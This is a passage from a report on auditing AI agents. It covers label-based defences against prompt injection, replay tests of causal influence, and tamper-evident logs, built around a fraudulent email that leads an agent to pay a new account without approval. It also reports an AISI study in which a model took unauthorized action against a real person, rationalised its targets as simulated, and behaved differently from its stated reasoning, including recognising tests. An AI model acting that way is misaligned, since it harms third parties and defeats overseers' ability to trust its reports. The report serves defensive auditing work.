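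This is label creep. The labels only become more restrictive as the run goes on, like the kernel markers that never change from 1 back to 0. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, divided among several agents, to test whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent it. Using more agents helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, such as having a separate agent handle a company's staff files. But labels still spread to other steps, even when each agent communicated directly with exactly the agents whose results it needed. The simulation used no language model, so it shows how labels spread under fixed rules, not how often real agents would run into trouble.

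### Fides: keeping the email out of the planning model's context

Fides reduces label creep by hiding some text from the model that plans the agent's steps. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the software stores the result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. A second, "quarantined" model can read the variable but has no tools. The payment could go like this:

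1. The planning model receives the invoice and the supplier's record in full, because both are trusted.
2. The mail search finds the email. The software stores its text as `#email_0`, and the planning model receives only that name.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether `#email_0` announces a new bank account, and restricts the answer to true or false. The answer is "true".
4. The planning model has the quarantined model extract the account number. The software stores the number as `#account_1`, with an untrusted label.
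5. The planning model requests a change of the supplier's account to `#account_1`. The software fills in account B and checks the labels.

The result depends on the company's policy. A policy can accept that only one bit from the email has reached the planning model, because a true-or-false answer can hardly carry an instruction. The account number is untrusted, so a policy that checks arguments would block the change, and the agent could still pay account A. A policy that checks only the context in which the model made the request would allow account B. The policies in Fides's published tests did not check arguments.

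### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

Google DeepMind's CaMeL writes the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design. A "privileged" model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. For the payment, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice("invoice.pdf")
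record = get_supplier(2207)
email = search_mail("bank details")
account = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Find the current account in: {record} {email}", Account)
send_money(account, invoice.amount)
```

The function `query_ai_assistant` calls a quarantined model. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. So `account` carries the tags of the supplier's record and the email, while `invoice.amount` carries only the invoice's. Before `send_money` runs, a policy checks the tags. A sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any transfer with a tainted recipient or amount, so it would stop the payment to account B.

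An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, but it can change the value of `account`. Label creep also remains on a smaller scale. If the quarantined model correctly returns account A from the supplier's record, the value still carries the email's tag, so the interpreter blocks a correct payment. The payment would go through if the program took the account directly from `record`, but the privileged model has to make that choice before the quarantined model reads the email.

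CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a set of states and tests the company's rules on every possible path through them. In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. A similar rule could require approval before a payment. The program above would fail because it has no approval step, which a check of the payment's labels would not catch. The software would then send the privileged model a description of the faulty path so that it could repair the plan.

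### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks that plant instructions in the data. The Microsoft researchers ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or Fides. The checks also stopped legitimate work, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

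| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, one label for the context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Task completion drops sharply in banking because many of the tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Hiding text in variables recovers only about a quarter of that loss. In travel, Fides did worse than the ordinary agent with checks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models date from 2024, so the losses would probably be smaller with current ones.

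The absence of successful attacks also depends on how the researchers labelled the data. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The figures here for CaMeL come from developers of rival systems. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of tasks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as Agent-Sentry.

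### Labels for individual arguments

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the lost work to systems that allow or block a whole tool call. If a user asks an agent to email a summary of a web page to their boss, the page should determine the text of the email but not the recipient. This distinction is useful, though the criticism is a little unfair to Fides and CaMeL, whose policies can inspect single arguments. The paper's system, PACT, gives every argument a role, such as "target", "command" or "content", and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. In the payment run, the email could supply the transfer's reference text but not its account number.

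On the three strongest of the five models tested, PACT stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed 38.1 to 46.4% of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. To do this, it needs correct roles and origins, which an automatic process has to supply. On 20 real MCP tools, that process identified 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins correctly.

Agent-Sentry also records the origin of each argument, but it first requires the model to state, with each tool call, which earlier reads an argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software then searches the earlier reads for the value. If the payment agent attributed account B to the employee's request, the search would find the number in the email and expose the mistake. The search can't check a reworded argument, so these are declared links that the software has partly checked.

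Agent-Sentry compares each call with patterns from earlier runs and with a list of known values, such as accounts. It sends the remaining doubtful cases to another model, which judges whether the action fits the user's request. On the two benchmarks, it blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but it had derived its rules from those same runs. When its developers tested the rules on held-out runs, the figures fell to 93.2% and 87.1%.

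The email in the payment example would be hard to catch. The judging model looks for commands where there should only be information, and Agent-Sentry acknowledges that the model may miss a fake invoice that looks genuine apart from the account number. It could miss a polite notice of new bank details for the same reason.

### Taking labels off

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless there are safe rules for removing labels. Raising data's trust is usually called "endorsement", and relaxing its secrecy is called "declassification". In the payment example, an employee could confirm account B by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. PACT supports such steps with role-specific certificates that preserve the original source, so an auditor would find a record of both the email and the confirmation.

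Software can also estimate which labels an output doesn't need. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. Attention alone doesn't prove whether the model used a passage, so *Sightline* trains a classifier on labelled examples and sets its threshold to limit how often it drops a true source. In replayed AgentDojo runs, the classifier removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. A policy that relied on the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack calls.

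*GIF* (2026) replaces all-or-nothing labels with a measure of how strongly small changes to a passage would shift the model's output. Xu and colleagues found that this measure falls almost to zero when the model is very confident, even if the passage determined the answer. This is a serious weakness for short decisions, such as whether to pay.

An auditor should ask the company to keep the original labels alongside the reduced set, because any mistake in the reduction removes a real source from the record.

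### Labels as audit evidence

In Fides and CaMeL, fixed rules produce labels as the agent acts, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a later reconstruction or the agent's own explanation. Labels are much more useful if they name their sources, because an "untrusted" label on the payment wouldn't show whether the email or something else was responsible. CaMeL's tags for `account` would list the supplier's record and the email but not the staff file. If the tracking worked correctly, this rules out the staff file as a direct source of the account number, which a copy of the context could not do. The software should log these tags for the actions it allows as well as those it blocks, since a successful fraud will be among the allowed ones.

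All of this depends on the first label being right. Suppose an earlier session took the note about approvals (R4) from a malicious web page. If the memory store didn't keep the page's label, the payment run would load the note as trusted. *Ghost in the Agent* points out that labels disappear between sessions unless the software saves them. Similarly, if a company trusts any email whose sender its mail server has authenticated, it would trust messages from a fraudster who had broken into the supplier's real mailbox.

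Labels can also miss influence that leaves no data in the action. Fides protects against explicit flows, in Denning's sense, but an observer may still learn secrets from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The Microsoft researchers decided that blocking such implicit flows would be too restrictive. Labels also cannot mark a step that the agent skipped, such as the missing approval.

A trusted label doesn't mean the agent had good grounds to act. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The planning model treated a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without checking the description. This broke no rule, and the context stayed trusted.

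An untrusted label means only that data could have flowed from the source to the action. Wang and colleagues call the corresponding link in a provenance graph a "candidate", meaning the content may have contributed to the action.

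## Testing whether a read changed an action

A provenance graph or a set of labels gives the auditor a list of reads that could have influenced an action. For the €9,400 payment (A2), that list contains all five reads. The easiest way to shorten it is to compare the text of each read with the text of the action.

### Matching texts

A search for account number B finds it only in the email (R3). A model couldn't have guessed a 22-character number, so it must have come from the email, either directly or through something the agent wrote after reading it. The amount is weaker evidence, because if the email also mentions €9,400, a match doesn't show whether the agent took it from the email or the invoice (R1). The search should ignore formatting, because an email may print an account number in groups of four while the bank's software expects no spaces.

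An exact search fails once the model rewords what it has read. *Ghost in the Agent* describes how NeuroTaint, its program for auditing finished runs, looks for looser matches in four steps:

1. Planted marker: the software adds a unique code to whatever a source returns, then searches later actions for the code.
2. Shared characters: the program finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
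3. Similar meaning: a small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the program measures how closely the two lists agree. The usual threshold is 0.60, rising to 0.85 for text from a search system or from memory.
4. Similar fragments: the program cuts a long document into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with the action, since one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long web page.

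The marker has to be in place before the run, so it doesn't help an auditor who arrives afterwards. It also puts text into the agent's context that the sender never wrote.

Similar meaning is much weaker evidence of a flow than a shared account number. NeuroTaint's developers tested it on 14 scenarios in which the agent's output shared a topic with a source but didn't come from it, and the program wrongly reported a flow in all 14. Such errors would be common in a finance department, where nearly every document is about suppliers and payments.

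No comparison of texts can find the effect of the stored note (R4), because the skipped approval left no text to match.

### Replaying the decision without a read

To test the note, the auditor can rerun the decision without it. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single replay proves little. The auditor has to repeat each version many times and compare how often the agent acts:

`effect = P(action | full context) − P(action | context without the read)`

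P is the probability that the agent takes the action. An effect of 0 means the read made no difference on average. An effect of 1 means the agent always acts with the read in its context and never without it. The effect can also be negative. For example, the finance department's reminder to phone suppliers might have made the change of account less likely if it had reached the model.

Suppose the auditor reruns the payment from the model call that requested the change of account (D1), 20 times with the full context and 20 times with each of three reads removed. The results here are invented:

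| Read removed | Replays that skipped approval | Replays that paid account B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| R3, the email | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| R4, the stored note | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| R5, the staff file | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The note's effect on skipping approval is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

`1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.18`

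so the effect probably lies between 0.62 and 0.98. This formula is rough for small samples with results close to 0 or 100%, and a method better suited to them (Newcombe's) gives 0.52 to 0.91. Either way, the note clearly mattered. Removing the staff file reduced the number of skipped approvals by one, an effect of 0.05 with a margin of about 0.16. The auditor can conclude that the file had no large effect, but 20 replays can't rule out a small one.

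These figures describe what the agent tends to do, but the auditor also wants to know whether the note caused it to skip approval for one particular payment. Without the note, the agent would still skip approval in about 3 runs out of 20, so about 16 of the 19 skipped approvals in runs with the note are due to it. The chance that the note made the difference in the original run is therefore about 84%, assuming it never prompts the agent to seek approval it would otherwise have skipped.

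Testing all five reads would take 120 replays: 20 for each read and 20 with the full context. Each replay covers both actions, so this is enough for all ten candidate links. A run with 200 reads would take 4,020 replays, and at the 95% level about ten reads with no effect would appear to have one by chance. Using the graph and text matching to choose a few reads, then testing only those, makes more sense.

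### What a replay needs

The auditor needs the same version of the model as well as the stored context. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the auditor can replay the context on the newer one, which may treat the note quite differently from the original.

The auditor must simulate the tools, because a replay with live ones could send another 120 payments to a fraudster. As long as the agent makes the same calls as before, the software can return the recorded results. But without the note, the agent may ask for approval, and the original run contains no answer to that request. The auditor can stop the replay there, because the request already shows that the note changed what the agent did. To find out what the agent would have done next, someone has to write a plausible answer or have another model generate one.

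The auditor also has to decide what to replace the read content with. Deleting the email leaves a search with no result, and the model may react to the gap. NeuroTaint instead uses a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found." The placeholder can still affect the agent, which might respond by searching somewhere else.

Changing a detail often reveals more than removing the whole text, which can show only that the text mattered somehow. If the auditor replaces account B in the email with a third account, C, and the agent then pays C, the account number in the email determined where the payment went. If the auditor lowers the limit in the note from €10,000 to €5,000 and the agent starts seeking approval for the €9,400, the agent was applying the limit.

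### When removing one read isn't enough

Suppose the fraudster sent two emails, both giving account B. If the auditor removes either one, the agent takes the number from the other. The formula therefore gives each email an effect of 0, although the agent would have paid account A if it had read neither. This is called overdetermination, which means that more than one cause was enough to produce the result.

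A less obvious case occurs in the payment run. By the time the agent requests the payment (D2), its context also contains its own request to change the account and the database's confirmation, both of which include account B. If the auditor waits until then to remove the email, the agent will still pay B. The replays above therefore start at D1, before the account number appears anywhere else in the context. For the same reason, the auditor has to check any notes and summaries that the agent wrote after the read.

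Sometimes an action depends on two reads together. The agent might accept the new account only because the email quotes the invoice's number correctly. Removing either the invoice or the email would then prevent the change, so each has an effect close to 1. These effects add up to more than 1, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as shares of the blame.

Testing every combination of reads would handle all these cases, but 30 reads have 2³⁰ combinations, so testing each one once would take about a billion runs. A practical shortcut is to search for every read that contains account B and remove them all at once. If the agent then pays account A, the auditor can put those reads back one at a time to see which are enough on their own to make it pay account B.

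### ContextCite and random removals

Trying a random sample of the combinations is another way to keep the number of runs down. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the context into sources, usually sentences, and scored each one as follows:

1. Remove a random selection of the sources, with each source having an even chance of staying.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would give its original output from what is left.
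3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the probability from which sources were present.

The simple model is

`ln(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d`

Here P is the probability of the original output, b is a constant, and vᵢ is 1 if source i stayed in the context and 0 if it didn't. The weight wᵢ is the source's score. The left-hand side maps probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, onto all real numbers, because a sum of weights can take any value. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it is why so few removals are enough. In one example, 32 removals produced accurate scores for 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

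Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers to questions, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, it matched or beat the alternatives, including one based on similarity of meaning. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. These are good results, but they concern single answers. In an agent's run, removing half of the context at random could take out the user's request or the invoice, and the auditor may learn little about the real decision from how the agent behaves without them.

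Random removal partly solves the problem of the two emails. Both are missing in about a quarter of the samples, so the simple model gives each email about half of their combined effect. But the scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. For any one of six emails, the other five are all missing in only about one in 32 samples, so its score falls to about a thirty-second of the combined effect. A fitting method that favours zero scores might then drop all six.

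The auditor would have to score the payment request that the agent made instead of asking for approval. If removing the note makes the agent likely to ask for approval first, the probability of an immediate payment request falls, and the note gets a high score. This scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

A later method saves most of the removals. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, started from the model's attention weights, on which *Sightline* also relies. A model calculates many sets of these weights in parallel, in components called heads, and some heads are much better guides to influence than others. Simply averaging the heads works for some models and fails badly for others. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

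`score of a source = sum over all heads of (trust in the head × attention the head gives the source)`

AT2 learns the trust values once per model, using 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new case then takes less than half the time of a single pass, whereas ContextCite needs at least 32 passes. On three small models, AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from many removals per case. AT2 can also score the sentences of a model's intermediate reasoning, which would help show whether a stated reason contributed to the final answer.

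AT2 needs the attention weights, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. Its scores predict what removal would do, so they have the same problems as removal, including overdetermination. *Sightline* and *GIF*, the two 2026 systems for reducing labels, make similar estimates from the model's internals. These methods are useful for choosing which reads to replay, but an auditor who has to defend a finding should also run the replay.

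### NeuroTaint: matching first, then a question about the cause

NeuroTaint, which appeared in April 2026, is an attempt to cover an agent's whole history, including its memory. *Ghost in the Agent* distinguishes three kinds of flow from a source to a sink:

- Explicit content propagation: text from the source reaches the action, perhaps in other words, as account B did.
- Implicit control influence: the source changes whether the agent acts or which tool it uses, but none of its text reaches the action. The note's effect on approval would be of this kind.
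- Asynchronous provenance reuse: the influence passes through memory or into a later session. This would apply if the note came from a web page that the agent had read weeks earlier.

Asynchronous reuse describes a route, so the program still has to find explicit or implicit evidence at the end of it.

NeuroTaint records the agent's tool calls in a graph. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the text. For each call to a sink, the audit collects the sources that have a path to it and runs the four text comparisons. If none finds a match, a second analysis replaces one source at a time with a placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

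This second analysis is weaker than a replay because it relies on another model's prediction instead of measuring what the agent does. One of the paper's examples describes querying the agent again, but the paper's prompt instructs a judging model to make a prediction from both versions of the history. The judging model also rates its own confidence, but that rating is not a calibrated probability. The method uses few tokens, averaging 457 per question.

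NeuroTaint runs its causal analysis only if text matching finds nothing. This causes a problem in the payment example, where account B in the payment order matches the email. The audit would report the email and never test the note.

The 400 scenarios on which the developers compared NeuroTaint with Fides form a benchmark called TaintBench. It covers 20 agent frameworks, and half of the scenarios contain a real flow from a source to a sink:

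| Measure | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of reported flows that are real) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real flows reported) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Implicit flows found | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Flows across sessions or agents found | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. Its developers built TaintBench around the three kinds of flow they had designed NeuroTaint to find, while Microsoft designed Fides to enforce rules during a run. A program that reported a flow in every scenario would score an F1 of 0.667, better than Fides, which suggests that TaintBench requires distinctions Fides was not designed to make. Fides raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 missed flows. A poor fit with those frameworks' tools could explain this as well as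 a weakness in the method could.

The systems performed almost equally on two older benchmarks, which test for unsafe actions. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu.

TaintBench's labels describe what each scenario should produce, which may differ from what happened in a particular run. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. The developers attribute much of this drop to the stronger model often stopping before it took the action, so there was sometimes no flow to find. Labels based on repeated replays would separate the detector's mistakes from cases where the agent stopped early, but would cost far more to produce.

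### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent for its reasons is easier than any of these tests. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent wrote before making the payment that sums under €10,000 need no second approval, the auditor has a declared link from the note to the payment.

Such a link can point to a source that supports an action but didn't cause it. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish "corroborative" attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from "contributive" attribution, which finds sources that led the model to make it. If asked to justify the payment, the agent could cite the invoice, which supports paying €9,400, and leave out the note, even if the note was the reason nobody approved the payment.

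Experimenters can measure how often a model's explanations leave out a real cause by planting hints in its input. They give the model the same task with and without a hint, such as a remark that favours one answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. The comparison without the hint is important because a model that ignored the hint has no reason to mention it.

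An auditor can do the same with the replays of the payment. About 16 of the 19 skipped approvals were due to the note. If only five of the 19 explanations mention the note, then at least about 11 left out the actual cause. An explanation that does mention it could still be wrong, since the agent would have skipped approval anyway in about three of the 19 cases.

### AISI's replays of a real incident

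The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used replays to investigate a serious incident. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorized action against the maintainer of a real software project who was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

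If a mistake about the maintainer caused the conduct, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in four steps:

1. They cut off the recorded run just before a key action and had the software compact the history into a summary, as it had done during the original test.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet.
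3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access answered its tool calls.
4. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether the action was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

The edits changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the action was out of scope and harmful. With all 16 edits, it still continued with the action in every replay. By the effect formula, the added information had an effect of about 0 on the action, even though the model could use it to answer questions correctly. A log would have recorded only that the information was in the context.

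An explicit instruction worked much better. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling the model not to proceed, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%), down from 100%, an effect of −0.88. They still found the three exceptions concerning, though they note that such limits would often be in the system or user instructions rather than in a summary.

The gap between answers and conduct gives auditors reason to be cautious about questioning a model after the event. Each question is a new model call with a different task, so the answer may not reveal how the model decided while it was working. The gap wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was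 real, the gap was clear in just three models.

The reasoning the models wrote while acting was also an incomplete guide. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays in which it continued included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, for example, often treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue.

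The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training which rewards completing tasks causes it, but they describe their evidence for this as indirect. A reviewer who relied on the stated reasons could easily approve the action. The researchers cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which the company's monitoring would probably have missed the conduct because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

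Simulated tools also limit what these replays can establish, because a model may act differently if it detects the simulation. The replay results exclude GPT-6 Astra for this reason. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. Opus 5.5 did not continue in the replays, but it also showed more signs of recognizing that its alignment might be under test, so its better conduct may not carry over to ordinary work.

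A replay of the payment with a simulated bank could have the same fault. The auditor should search the replayed reasoning for remarks about tests or fake results, and check that replays with the full context usually reproduce the agent's original action. If the agent skipped approval in the original run but seeks it in most of these replays, something about the replay is probably changing its behaviour, and the auditor can't yet draw conclusions about the note.

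## Storing the record: tampering, privacy, volume and retention

Every replay of the payment starts from a stored copy of the agent's context. If someone in finance had changed account B to account A in the stored email (R3), the replays would produce wrong results, and the auditor might never find out why. The company can make such edits detectable, but the same methods can't detect a read that the software never recorded, and they make personal data harder to delete.

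### A hash chain for the payment run

In a hash chain, every entry in the log has a hash calculated from the previous hash and the new record:

`h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)`

H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two texts end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The payment run has seven entries. Suppose somebody edits the third so that the email gives account A. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

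| Entry | Record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1, invoice | `4c1a` | `4c1a` |
| 2 | R2, supplier's record | `e07b` | `e07b` |
| 3 | R3, email (edited) | `91d5` | `2f88` |
| 4 | R4, stored note | `6ab2` | `c370` |
| 5 | R5, staff file | `d93e` | `15fc` |
| 6 | A1, change of account | `08c4` | `b6e1` |
| 7 | A2, payment | `7f60` | `4a9d` |

The edited email no longer matches `91d5`, so a check of the chain fails at entry 3. If the editor replaces that hash with `2f88`, the check fails at entry 4, because the software calculated `6ab2` from the old value. To pass the check, the editor has to replace all five hashes from entry 3 onwards, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. The new chain is consistent, but its last hash is now `4a9d` instead of `7f60`.

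The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody the editor doesn't control already holds `7f60`. As Zorz explains in *Halo-record* (2026), this witness should regularly store the latest hash and the number of entries. If somebody cuts off the end of the log, the count shows how many entries are missing.

The witness could be the company's external auditor, or a timestamping service that signs each hash with the time it arrived. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also considers blockchains and public logs, and points out that an append-only log run by the same organization still requires outsiders to trust that organization. If the company sends the witness the latest hash only at midnight, a fraudster has nearly 15 hours after the agent reads the email at 09:14 to rewrite the entry undetected.

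### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest hash, an auditor needs every later record in the chain. This is slow for a long log, and it exposes records that have nothing to do with the case. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. For four records:

`root = H( H( H(R1) ‖ H(R2) ) ‖ H( H(R3) ‖ H(R4) ) )`

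To show that R3 belongs to this tree, the company gives the auditor R3, H(R4), and the combined hash of R1 and R2. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the root that the witness holds. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a million entries need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for agents' actions, cites an earlier design whose proofs take 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order. Certificate Transparency, the public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has worked this way for years.

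Developers can combine the two methods. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) chains an agent's entries, groups them into Merkle trees and puts the roots on a blockchain. It explicitly does not aim to guarantee a complete record, because the system can protect only the entries it receives.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this limit applies to any log that only the audited party writes. In the payment run, the agent might never open the staff file, or it might open the file and the software might leave out the entry. Both histories produce the same log with the same hashes, so a check that uses only the log must give the same result for both. Storing the latest hash elsewhere doesn't help, because the entry was already missing when the software calculated the hash.

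An entry can also be false from the start. If the software logs the wrong version of the supplier's record, the chain preserves that error just as it would preserve a correct entry.

In most agent software, only the software itself writes the agent's record. This was true of all 16 agent frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) examined. AI models and a panel of people then read records from 14 tasks. They identified what had gone wrong in up to 90% of runs, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations researchers had made to the records. Zhao reports another test in which a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The remedy is a second log, written from outside the agent's software, that an auditor can compare with the agent's own.

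### Signatures from the source, and attested hardware

The data source can be that second writer. Suppose the mail server signs a short statement each time it releases a message, giving the message number, the hash of the text, the account that requested it and the time. The agent's software stores the statement with its entry for R3. If anyone in the finance department later alters the stored email, it will no longer match the signed hash. They could hide the change only if they also had the server's signing key.

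The signature shows that the server released this text to the agent's account, but not that the text reached the model or that the sender was honest. The agent's software can discard a signed statement, so the server has to keep its own copy.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) builds on this idea. The user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own parts of a run under a shared trace identifier. The paper acknowledges that this design fails if a service refuses to record or if all the parties collude. Collusion is a serious problem in the payment example because one company runs the agent, the mail server and the supplier database. The bank's records are the only ones the company can't rewrite.

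Attested hardware can show whether the recording software was the approved version. A protected chip measures the software as it starts, usually by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. An auditor can compare that hash with the hash of the version the company had reviewed. This would expose a recorder that somebody had secretly modified to skip certain files, but not a bug in the approved version. The defect that left files out of Copilot's audit log was in Microsoft's official software, so the hashes would have matched despite the defect.

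### Proposals at the IETF

Developers have posted several proposals for agents' records at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the token-exchange standard. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log format with a hash chain for each session and optional signatures. The latest version, dated 19 August 2026, requires software to put every record into one standard layout before hashing it, because the same data would produce a different hash if its fields were in another order.

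The August version added a rule for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The software must log the authorization decision before any action that moves money or changes something outside the agent, and write a second entry afterwards. For the €9,400 payment, the first entry would record the authorization decision before the money left. A log written only afterwards can't prove that any check came first. Sharif also treats an agent's record of itself as weaker evidence, and recommends a separate recording component, such as a gateway, for agents with stronger forms of identity.

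But the format is poorly suited to reads because it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. For a tool's response, the log must contain the tool's name, a hash of the response and a link to the call, whose parameters are also only hashed. For R3, an auditor would learn that the mail search had returned something, but not which emails. They could hash copies from the mailbox, but the hashes would match only if the emails and their layout were the same. A company using this format would need to add fields for the message number and version, and keep the text in a separate store, which the draft allows.

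The IETF lists both Sharif's document and the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, last updated on 7 September 2026, as individual drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. These two expire on 19 February and 11 March 2027. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) also asked the IETF for a session on the subject, usually a step towards a working group, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. A vendor that advertises compliance with "the IETF standard" for agent logs is therefore overstating the status of these drafts.

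Another draft posted with the IETF would have an independent custodian hold the evidence and require that omissions be detectable. A fourth draft, on agents' identities, which a working group backs, requires tamper-evident audit records. According to Zhao, the minimum fields for those records include the action but not details such as the recipient, so a compliant log might not show that the money went to account B.

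### Existing tools

None of the system descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed mentions tamper-evident, signed or attested traces, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a monitoring tool protects its log. They argue that ordinary logs are good enough for debugging because the people who read the log also produced it. They also warn that attestation can't make an inferred link correct. If a reviewer wrongly concluded that the staff file had influenced the payment, a hash chain would protect that conclusion too.

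Halo-record, one of the newer open-source tools, is a small Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and records its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, and a customer can check the chain without the vendor's permission. The package can also import records from OpenTelemetry and MCP servers. Kuan plans to fund the work by selling a witness service. He told Zorz in August 2026 that most users were engineers and security researchers trying it out. Because the package runs inside the agent, it can miss the same reads as any other record kept by the agent's software, such as reads by a script the agent starts.

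### The log as a store of secrets

A complete read log is also dangerous. Only the human resources department can open the staff file in the document store (R5), but once the agent has read the file, its text is also in the log. An engineer with access to the log for fixing slow tool calls could read it there. The same log holds suppliers' bank details, emails and perhaps passwords found in a file. Wang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, provenance systems can themselves become a security risk. An intruder could get the company's secrets by stealing the log instead of breaking into each system separately.

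The company has four main ways to reduce the damage:

| Method | What a thief gets | What an auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
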